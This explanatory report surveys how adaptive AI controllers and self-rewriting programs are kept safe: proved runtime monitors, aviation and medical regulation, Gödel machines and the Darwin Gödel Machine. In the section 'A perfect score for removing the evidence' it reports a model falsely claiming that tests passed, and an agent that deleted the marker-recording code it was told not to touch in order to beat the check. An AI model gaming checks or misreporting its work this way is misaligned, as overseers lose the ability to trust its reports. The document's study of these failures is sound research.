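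KeYmaera X derives both monitors from the proved model and proves them correct. The main theorem is that if the car starts in a safe state and the world behaves as modelled, every state the learner reaches is safe. The theorem holds during and after training, for any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Crashes, lost cars and surprises

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting or losing it. The learner used Q-learning and could accelerate, brake or hold its speed relative to the car in front. After training, they ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable.

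They then repeated the experiment in a world that departed from the model, in which the gap between the cars had a 5% probability of suddenly shrinking by 2 units. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

| World | Learner | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
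| With sudden changes | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With sudden changes | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The theorem guarantees the absence of crashes in the first row. The monitored learner also more often followed the other car steadily, but it still lost that car from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their method fell behind less often than ordinary learning, but in their own figures it fell behind more than five times as often. Falling behind does not violate the proved requirement, so the monitors did not prevent it.

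The ordinary learner was also a weak baseline, since it still crashed from 82% of the starting states after 100,000 steps. Fulton and Platzer chose a simple algorithm and call the experiments preliminary. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a monitor would improve a well-trained controller.

The theorem no longer applied in the changed world, so the five crashes there do not contradict it. Fulton and Platzer attribute all such crashes to the sudden changes, which can leave a car that was keeping a safe distance without enough room to stop.

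Their decision to allow every action after a surprise is more debatable. They argue that a proof about an inaccurate model is not a good reason to forbid an action. A Simplex design would switch to the fallback instead, which seems safer when the surprise is small and braking still works. But if braking unexpectedly makes the car skid, the learner may need the freedom to try something else.

Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to conditions that the model describes. This reduced crashes from 41 to 34 at the 50% disturbance level, but only from 3 to 2 at the 5% level.

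Engineers can prepare for some surprises by proving safety under several models in advance. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe a learner that may take only actions that are safe under every model it has not yet ruled out. For example, if a car's brakes might deliver either 5 or 2.5 m/s², then at 10 m/s the car needs 21.8 metres ahead of it before it may accelerate. If the brakes were known to deliver 5, 11.4 metres would be enough. Once a gentle stop shows that they do, the learner discards the weaker model and can use the shorter distance. The guarantee holds as long as one of the models is accurate.

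*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a vehicle whose exact braking strength is unknown repeatedly drives towards a wall. The controller chooses a starting speed that is safe under a cautious estimate of that strength, brakes fully and measures the deceleration. With 20 metres to stop and brakes that deliver between 2.5 and 5 m/s², the first speed would be 10 m/s. If the brakes actually deliver 5 m/s², repeated measurements allow the speed to rise towards 14.1 m/s. Because the measurements contain noise, the safety guarantee has a small chance of failing.

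### Shielding

*Shielding* applies the same principle to systems with a finite number of states. Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, such as "the robot never enters the stairwell". A program then works out which actions could lead to a state from which a violation is unavoidable, and the shield blocks those actions. If a robot always slides one square further than commanded, the shield must stop it from moving towards the stairwell from two squares away.

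*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) groups shielding with Fulton and Platzer's method as "formally constrained reinforcement learning". Fulton and Platzer object that the logic used for shielding cannot describe continuous motion. To shield a car, engineers would have to divide its speeds and positions into a finite number of steps and show that nothing dangerous can happen between them.

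### Monitoring assumptions instead of requirements

Fulton and Platzer's model monitor is an example of a more general idea that John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, had proposed for adaptive aircraft. In *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (2008), Rushby argues that part of an adaptive system's design doesn't happen until the system is in operation, so part of the safety checking should happen then too.

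Rushby expects a monitor that checks the software requirements, the obvious choice, to be ineffective. Software requirements are usually too local, so each part can meet its own while the whole system is in a bad state. The DO-178 process is also good at removing bugs that would violate the requirements.

His example is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, and some of its fuel tanks were critically low. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the system gave control to the "healthiest". Both had faults, and the one it chose could not send commands. The backup systems did not take over because the two computers indicated that they had not both failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

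Rushby proposes monitoring the assumptions of a system's *safety case*, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The argument shows that the system meets its safety claims if certain assumptions hold. A monitor that detects a failed assumption can trigger a recovery before the system does harm.

In the car example, a monitor for the assumption "the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s²" could raise the alarm the first time the driver brakes gently on a wet road, while a monitor for the requirement "do not hit anything" would raise it at the moment of the crash. NASA's Confidence Tool, by contrast, estimated the uncertainty in the network's output.

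Some assumptions are hard to monitor. Rushby analysed a self-checking pair, two computers that calculate the same result and shut down if they disagree. The proof depends on the assumption that the computers produce different outputs if both fail, and no sensor can confirm this in advance.

False alarms can also be dangerous. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a violent upset when their flight displays went blank. The monitoring system had reset the displays because the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, a rate the system treated as implausible.

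Rushby expected a monitor to switch an aircraft into its adaptive mode after damage, so false alarms matter a great deal. Suppose that one flight in a million needs the adaptive mode, and that failing to switch is as harmful as switching by mistake. A monitor that misses half the emergencies fails to switch when needed on one flight in two million. If it also switches by mistake on one flight in 100,000, the mistaken switches do 20 times as much harm as the missed emergencies.

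An assessor may be willing to estimate the probability that a simple, formally verified monitor is perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Littlewood and Rushby showed that, under suitable conditions, the probability that the monitor is imperfect can be multiplied by the probability that the main system fails. If each is one in 1,000, the product is one in a million. Rushby warns that the most likely flaw is in the safety case itself, which would leave the monitor correctly checking the wrong things. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) therefore call for each step of a safety argument to be deductive, even if this requires more evidence.

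### Runtime assurance in flight

In aviation, this kind of protection is called *runtime assurance*. ASTM International's standard for it, F3269, covers aircraft functions too complex to verify in the usual way. Military jets already carry a system that works on the same principle, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. If the system predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

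Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a less abrupt system on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for trying out new flight software. Their system, Guardrails, does not wait until the last moment and then take over completely. It mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

1. It uses a simplified model to predict the aircraft's path if the turn began immediately.
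2. It finds the smallest safety margin, h, along that path.
3. It sends the command (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh) and β sets how sharply the system intervenes.

If β is 1, a margin of 3 gives the backup a 5% share of the command, a margin of 0.7 gives it half, and a margin of zero gives it everything. In the model, the aircraft therefore cannot leave the region from which the turn is safe. The proof holds for any pilot commands, so it would also cover a neural network that kept learning.

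The system completed all 14 tests in September 2024. The limits included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary around restricted airspace and a maximum load of 4 g. The test pilot tried to break them, in one case repeatedly over 10 minutes. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and out of the restricted airspace, but the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g.

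Singletary and colleagues explain that the overshoot happened because the real aircraft responds to commands in a more complicated way than the model does. The model represents the F-16 as a single point and leaves out wind and changes in airspeed, although the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. A small extra margin would have corrected the overshoot, but engineers would not know how large to make it for a damaged aircraft.

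The flights also had a human pilot rather than a neural network. AI agents have flown the same aircraft in a US military research programme, after what *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a rigorous build-up through software and hardware simulations. A pilot trying to break the limits is a good substitute for an untrusted controller, but a network might change its commands much faster than a human can. That could matter because the aircraft already bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

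### Sensors, fallbacks and caution

A monitor relies on its measurements. The braking rule needs the distance ahead, which a neural network in a self-driving car may estimate from camera images. If engineers know that the estimate is never more than 1 metre too long, they can add 1 metre to the required distance. But if the network fails to detect a parked lorry, the rule permits the car to accelerate into it. Fulton and Platzer note that nobody has found a general way to specify correct perception formally. A monitor may also measure the wrong quantity, as the F-15's did in one simulated roll.

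The fallback must also work when the monitor switches to it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses a braking rule to define safe states for learned cruise controllers, and requires that the cars never collide, even between the controller's decisions. But its simulated cars can change their relative speed at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, a car closing at 10 m/s needs only half a metre to avoid a collision. A proof that assumes this braking is still valid for the model, but it would not protect a real car.

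An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and damage may make its fallback controller unsafe. In the usual Simplex design, the learner handles normal operation and the trusted controller handles emergencies. Rushby's example of a damaged aircraft reverses these roles, because the learner takes over when the ordinary controller can no longer fly the aircraft safely. The monitor can then detect when a switch is needed, but it has no proved controller to switch back to.

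A cautious monitor can cancel much of the benefit of learning. If engineers assume the weakest possible brakes, the car keeps a long distance even when its brakes are excellent. Guardrails also began to intervene while the aircraft was still relatively far above the altitude floor.

Engineers can recover some of this freedom with a stronger fallback. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) models a car whose normal controller brakes gently for comfort, while its safety controller can brake at full force. Stopping from 30 m/s takes 150 metres at 3 m/s² but only 56 metres at 8 m/s², so the safety controller can take over much later. Better predictions also help. Xiang and colleagues describe a version of Simplex that recalculates, during operation, where the system could go. Each calculation takes tens of milliseconds and lets the complex controller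 operate in more situations.

Many requirements cannot be written as conditions on physical quantities such as speed or distance. The stop-sign proof shows that the car will stop in time, but it assumes that the sign's position is already known. No comparable formula determines whether a camera image contains a stop sign.

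## What regulators accept: frozen models and pre-approved changes

Engineers could prove the braking rule because it concerns speed and distance. Nobody has such a rule for networks that read camera images or medical scans, but regulators still have to decide whether to approve them. They usually approve one frozen version. If the developer changes the weights, the new version needs its own assurance unless the regulator agreed to that change in advance. Aviation authorities mostly require new assurance, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also approves plans for future changes.

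### "Learned" and "learning" AI at the FAA

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates "learned" AI, which finishes its training before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Frozen networks belong to the first category and adaptive networks to the second.

For learned AI, the developer shows during design that the system is safe. The developer may then collect data in service and train a better version, but that version must also go through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often developers can update, and it wants methods that match the assurance effort to the revision.

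The same procedure cannot work for learning AI, because nobody can qualify every version. The FAA concludes that assurance has to cover the learning itself. For the valve neuron, this would mean showing that every weight the rule can reach is safe, not just 0.8. The FAA is concerned that a system could learn something inaccurate, or something true only in unusual conditions, and become less safe than it was at first. It suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification.

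Such regulations are not close. The FAA calls assurance methods for AI that keeps learning in operation a "lower priority" and expects them to stay at the earliest stage of research for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. For AI that is frozen after training and used in highly critical systems, it thinks internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts in late September 2026.

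The roadmap also calls for research on runtime assurance, the approach that Guardrails used on the X-62A. The FAA wants to know why, if the backup system can guarantee safety, it is not the main system. The answer is easy for the car approaching a stop sign, because braking is safe but a car that only brakes can't reach its destination.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, is guidance for developers and not yet law. Its central idea is *learning assurance*, the planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with data it has not seen before. Developers can show this for a network that has finished learning, but later updates could introduce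 new errors.

EASA also limits how much harm a failure could do. For networks that learn from labelled examples, it will initially accept airborne applications only below Levels A and B, the two most critical. For networks that learn from unlabelled data, it will accept only Level D, because the methods for checking them are less mature.

EASA (2026) opened a third issue for comment in June. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself allow networks that adapt in operation, because a developer can train a network by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight.

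According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of this draft, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and aims for bounded uncertainty instead. Developers must describe precisely the conditions in which the system will work, and they may gather evidence in "shadow operations". The F-15's 2003 flights, with the learning network disconnected from the controls, were an early trial of this kind.

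EASA began turning the guidance into rules in November 2025, with a proposal called NPA 2025-07. EASA wrote it in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to *Christmas Challenge*, from the industry site 120magl, the proposed specifications exclude online learning systems and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The site adds that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the general framework to areas such as airworthiness and air traffic management.

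### A standard for frozen networks

The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a standard for machine learning in aviation to fill the gap left by DO-178C. According to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only non-adaptive networks trained on labelled examples, in systems that the hazard assessment places at Level C or below.

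The committee deliberately excluded online learning to limit risk. The draft treats a network in service like other software, as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. An adaptive network does not fit this division, because an update could move it from one category to the other during a flight.

Even this narrow standard has taken a long time. The joint committee was formed in 2019, and its first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

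No civil aviation authority appears to have certified an aircraft with an adaptive neural network. One could have been approved without a general standard, because the FAA can agree special conditions with a single applicant before general rules exist. But neither the FAA nor EASA mentions such an approval in its plans, and the FAA still described learning systems as a research topic in 2024.

### Change control plans for medical devices

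A manufacturer of medical software normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, had such a plan before the law. The software helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and estimating image quality. In one study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists judged the images from 98.8% of the patients good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

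The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes. The manufacturer must state how large a change would have to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It must also give the measures, pass marks and methods for testing the changes the protocol covers.

The FDA's general guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. Suppose that a company with similar software wants to support a new ultrasound probe:

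1. *Description of modifications.* The company lists the specific changes it intends to make. Here it would retrain the network on images from the new probe. It also says whether people or software will carry out the update, and whether every device will receive the same version. The device must keep its intended use, so the plan could not turn a program that guides scans into one that diagnoses heart disease.
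2. *Modification protocol.* The company explains how it will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release it. It keeps the test images separate from the training images and fixes the pass mark in advance. It also explains how it will inform users and watch for problems afterwards. If the new version fails, the company cannot release it under the plan.
3. *Impact assessment.* The company compares the changed device with the original. Support for another probe is a benefit, but the network might become worse with the old probe or for some groups of patients. The company must explain how its tests would reveal this, and consider how several changes might affect one another.

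The pass mark is a statistical requirement. Suppose the network must judge image quality correctly at least 90% of the time, and the company requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to be above 90%. A version that is right on 372 of 400 test images (93%) passes because the lower end is about 90.5%. A version that is right on 93 of 100 has the same accuracy but fails because the lower end is only about 88%.

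If each version is compared only with the one before and may be up to 2 percentage points worse, five updates could reduce accuracy from 93% to 83% without failing a test. A fixed minimum accuracy prevents this gradual decline.

Frequent updates also give inadequate versions more chances to pass by luck. Suppose each inadequate version has a 2.5% chance of passing. If a program produces 20 such versions and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A plan for frequent automatic updates would therefore need a stricter test or a limit on the number of attempts.

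The FDA's guidance lets manufacturers propose plans for automatic updates and for versions adapted to one hospital or patient, but this doesn't show that any authorised network updates itself without a person releasing the update. In 2019 the FDA said that the AI devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, its term for frozen ones.

Some medical devices do adjust themselves, although not by retraining a neural network. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, an insulin pump that the FDA cleared in May 2023, has software that starts from the user's body weight and adapts the doses to the user's glucose readings. No one approves each adjustment, but the FDA reviewed the rule for making them as part of the software. In a 13-week trial with 326 people, average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. A trial like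 this tests the device and its adaptation together, but it cannot cover every patient or every sequence of readings.

### Continued learning under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act allows high-risk systems to continue learning, but Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

Such a loop can arise with a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain symptom would develop sepsis without treatment. The program warns doctors whenever the risk is above 20%, so they treat all 100, and only 10 fall ill. If the program then learns from the hospital's records without accounting for the treatment, it will estimate the risk at 10% and stop warning. If the doctors treat only when warned, 40 of the next 100 patients will fall ill.

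Under Article 43, before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

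This resembles an FDA plan, except that the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan itself, whereas the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess their own systems. The provider must also describe the changes and their effect on performance, so stating that the network "will improve with use" would not be enough. A more precise description could include a certified region of weights.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a third party whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider and take on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrains a purchased program on its own patients' data might face this question. CERRE adds that the original provider may also have new obligations, and calls for clearer limits on them.

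The Act applies to aircraft mainly through EASA's rules. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the section that contains the duty to control feedback loops. The exemption for predetermined changes is in a different section, so aircraft developers cannot assume it applies to them.

The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. According to the Council of the EU, they were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

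### How much formal proof counts

None of these procedures requires a formal proof that a network is safe. The SAE and EUROCAE committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The FDA's plans depend on test data and pass marks, and the AI Act requires providers to document their validation and testing. In September, EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that the evidence should be proportionate to a system's effect on safety and operations.

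Developers can still offer a proof as evidence. DO-178C has a supplement that gives credit for formal methods, and under the FAA's roadmap, criteria for choosing suitable formal methods could be part of future assurance. But the roadmap lists the use of formal methods for AI as a research topic, not as an accepted way to comply. EASA and Collins Aerospace also studied the subject in a project called ForMuLA, which applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last.

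A proof would also cover only part of what regulators ask for. A network verifier can prove that small changes to an image do not alter a network's answer, but regulators need evidence that the training images represent the patients in a particular hospital, which the verifier cannot provide.

### Whether freezing makes a system safer

The main argument for freezing a model is that the system in use is the one that passed the tests. Investigators can run the same version again after an accident, and the developer can restore the previous version if an update makes the system worse.

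The F-15 flights support this argument, because the stability margins that engineers calculated for fixed weights no longer applied once the weights changed. Outside aviation, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in March 2016, after users had taught it to write abusive messages. Tests before release could not have covered what Tay would learn from those users.

A model with frozen weights can still perform worse when the conditions around it change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the program was raising false alarms. The program was not learning from the new patients, so it did not correct itself. Because of this risk, EASA advises authorities to ask how developers will detect changes in the data and declining performance after release.

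A frozen network can also preserve a mistake. The F-15's frozen network was trained on data for the wrong engine nozzles and would have kept giving the same wrong values, whereas the learning system could estimate corrections in flight.

These examples do not show that continuous learning would have been safer. An adaptive sepsis program might have adjusted to the pandemic, or it might have fallen into the feedback loop described above. The hospital also had a safe alternative, since its staff could care for patients without the program.

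When conditions change slowly, developers can release a series of frozen versions. Suppose a network's accuracy starts at 95%, falls by half a percentage point a month and must stay above 92%. The developer has less than six months to replace it. If retraining, testing and approval take nine months, the old version will be inadequate for the last three. A pre-approved plan that shortens the process to four months lets the developer replace the network in time, without allowing it to change itself in use.

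No release procedure is fast enough for a controller that must respond to a broken wing within seconds. Neural-Fly, the drone controller that adapts to the wind, changes its coefficients too often for anyone to approve each version. To approve such a controller, a regulator would have to accept evidence about the learning rule rather than about each version, but the aviation standard now in preparation excludes controllers that learn in flight.

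## Self-rewriting programs: from required proofs to tests

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that would rewrite itself without approval from a regulator or an engineer, but only after proving that each change is worthwhile. Few other designs for self-changing programs require theorem proving for every change. Nobody appears to have built a practical Gödel machine, and the best-known programs that now carry the name rewrite themselves based on test results instead.

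### A program that must prove its changes worthwhile

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. The other searches for new code and a proof that running it would be an improvement. When it finds both, the machine runs the code, which may rewrite any part of the program, including the search for proofs.

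The machine has to prove that

expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of carrying on unchanged

Utility is a number that the designer defines, such as the total reward the machine will receive from now until it stops running. Time spent computing lowers the utility.

The proofs start from axioms, which the machine accepts without proof. They cover six subjects:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
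- rewards and costs, such as 3 points for a certain signal from a sensor
- the environment and how it may respond to the machine's actions
- arithmetic and probability
- the machine's own starting code
- the utility function

To find proofs, the machine runs short programs that write them, and gives shorter programs more time. If the programming language has ten instructions, a given program of six instructions gets about a millionth of the search time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write the proof, the whole search takes up to about 2 billion steps. For a program of twelve instructions that also needs 1,000 steps, the search takes up to about 2 quadrillion. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in order of complexity because it multiplies the program's running time by a factor that does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but that factor can be enormous.

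### Optimal relative to the axioms

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", which means that switching now is worth more than continuing to search for another rewrite. Suppose one rewrite would add 10 units of utility, but the search would soon find another that adds 15, even after subtracting the utility lost by waiting. Continuing to search is then better, so the machine cannot prove from true axioms that it should switch to the first rewrite.

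The theorem assumes that the axioms do not contradict one another, but consistent axioms can still be wrong. If an axiom gives a car's maximum braking deceleration as 5 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², the machine could prove that a rewrite is worthwhile even though it would make the car crash.

The machine must also ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much about such improvements either. But people often adopt changes after testing them, without any proof. Schmidhuber's earlier programs did the same, using a "success-story algorithm" that undid self-modifications unless rewards had come faster since the change.

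Writing suitable axioms is probably the greatest practical difficulty. When the weight of the valve neuron changes from 0.8 to 0.95, it takes one line to prove that the output still never exceeds 1. To prove that the change raises expected utility, the machine would also need the probabilities of future sensor readings and the value of each valve setting. In a harder example from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), even an extra testing tool may not help a program that writes code with a language model, because a tool designed for one setup may confuse the model in another. AI agents have made proofs easier to produce, but nobody has axioms that predict how a language model will respond to a new tool. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the optimality guarantee to another self-improving design, but people still have to supply the axioms and the utility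 function.

### Why a program cannot simply trust its successor

A program that replaces its own proof searcher must also be able to rely on the new one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose program A acts only when it can prove, in a logic called T, that the action is safe. One possible action is to build B, a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same logic.

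1. Before building B, A must prove that B's actions will be safe.
2. A cannot check those actions one by one, because B will face situations that A has not foreseen. A knows only that B will prove each action safe in T before taking it.
3. A therefore needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe".
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P itself.
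5. A can therefore establish the principle only for actions that it can already prove safe, which rules out a general approval of B's future decisions.

T cannot prove the principle for every statement, as the example "1 = 0" shows. Since 1 = 0 is false, "if T proves 1 = 0, then 1 = 0" means that T never proves 1 = 0, and therefore that T is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

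One way around the obstacle is to give A a stronger logic than B by adding an axiom that T is trustworthy. But then each successor has a weaker logic than the program that built it. A program that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that the logic below it is trustworthy, can approve ten generations of successors before the original problem returns.

Other replies restrict the setting or the kind of guarantee. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) builds on a proof that some agents can approve similar successors if they can first prove certain convenient facts about their environment. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* has lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem because results about probabilities seem strong enough. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski adds that a good property is unlikely to pass from one version to the next on its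 own, so researchers have to analyse the whole agent's design.

Engineers can also keep the proof checker fixed and let the program rewrite everything else. The program then never has to prove its own logic trustworthy, because the engineers have taken responsibility for that. The proved monitor for the braking car works this way, but a Gödel machine is meant to be able to rewrite its checker too.

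### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped the proof requirement but kept the self-rewriting. Their system starts with a *coding agent*, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model is a neural network with frozen weights, and the agent rewrites only the code around it, such as the model's instructions, its tools and the order of the steps.

Each round has four steps:

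1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and puts it in the archive if it can still edit code.

A low score does not exclude an agent from the archive, but it makes the agent less likely to become a parent, as does having many working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. An agent that solves 20% and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.047.

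The researchers ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software, and another 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The table gives the best scores on samples of the tasks, including the best scores of three simpler versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
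| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive seems to have mattered, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that accepted only higher scores would have discarded them. The final agent did about as well as a leading open-source agent that people had designed, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks.

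On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a smaller gain than on the sample. The sample had only 50 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the highest of many such noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

The improvements also carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rewritten code raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the code developed for Polyglot raised the score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

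One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Only about half of the new agents could still edit code.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model. After long sessions, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a set of tests and that all had passed, although it had not run any.

The researchers made the agent's code insert special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent's score, from 0 to 2, depended on avoiding such imitations and using tools.

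One agent scored 1.67 with partly effective remedies, such as deleting the invented results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could no longer detect the problem.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents and report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible. Hiding it was not enough, because the check relied on records produced by code that the agents could edit. In the main experiment, the model that proposed features could see the private tests for the tasks, but the researchers inspected the changes and found no sign that agents had copied the answers.

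### Dividing an error budget

A benchmark score can also mislead by chance, so a program that tests many useless changes will probably accept some of them. Frequent updates under a medical device's change plan carry the same risk.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. They set a total error budget and divide it among the tests. If a 5% budget is divided equally among 100 changes, each test may have a false-acceptance rate of at most 0.05%. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the total risk is at most 5%. This holds even if the program chooses later changes based on earlier results, as long as each test is valid given those results.

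If nobody knows how many changes there will be, test number k can receive 5%/(k(k + 1)). The first three tests then get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total stays below 5% however many tests are run.

Stricter tests need more evidence. One simple test that Wu and colleagues describe accepts a change if

average gain > √(2 ln(1/α)/n)

where α is the permitted error rate and n the number of tasks on which the old and new versions compete. For an observed gain of 10 percentage points, a 5% error rate requires about 600 tasks and a 0.05% rate about 1,520. A gain of 2 points at the stricter rate requires about 38,000. With 200 tasks, the most that the Darwin Gödel Machine used for an agent, a change would need a gain of about 28 points. That system improved by 30 points over a whole run, so probably none of its individual changes would have passed. Sharper tests need fewer tasks, but small improvements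 remain expensive to confirm.

Wu and colleagues tried their method on a program that adjusts the settings of a numerical calculation. When the program accepted any change that did well on eight sample problems, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, no run did, and the final settings solved 77.7% of the problems instead of 75.8%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. Testing every change at the 5% level, without dividing a budget, also produced no errors and needed fewer evaluations than the error budget did.

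They also applied the method to the weights of a neural network that classifies images. The program trained three copies of the network further at different learning rates, chose the most promising copy and compared it with the original on 25,000 random draws from a fixed set of images. Only the copy was right on 3,941 draws and only the original on 954, so the program adopted the copy's weights. In the next round, the best copy at first seemed 0.4 points better than the current network, but in the comparison only the copy was right on 401 draws and only the current network on 405, so the program kept the current weights. Each comparison took about half a minute, after more than an hour of training. This is fast enough for a series of frozen versions, but not for a controller whose weights change 80 times a second.

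The guarantee also depends on a *protected verification layer*. The program may not rewrite the evaluator, the confirmation data, the test or the record of how much of the budget it has used. If the goal or the evaluator changes, earlier approvals no longer count.

### Successors in 2026

A strict error budget can stop a program from improving at all. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) therefore limit the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. The changes affect the code and instructions around a frozen language model, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

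Their method, TRUST, relaxes the test as the program accepts more changes, because one mistake is then a smaller share of the total. In their main experiments, the error budget was 30% over 30 rounds. If the program divides it evenly among the rounds, the first test has an error rate of 1%. After three accepted changes, the same 1% share of the budget allows an error rate of 4%. TRUST counts a change as bad only if it lowers the true score by at least 10 percentage points.

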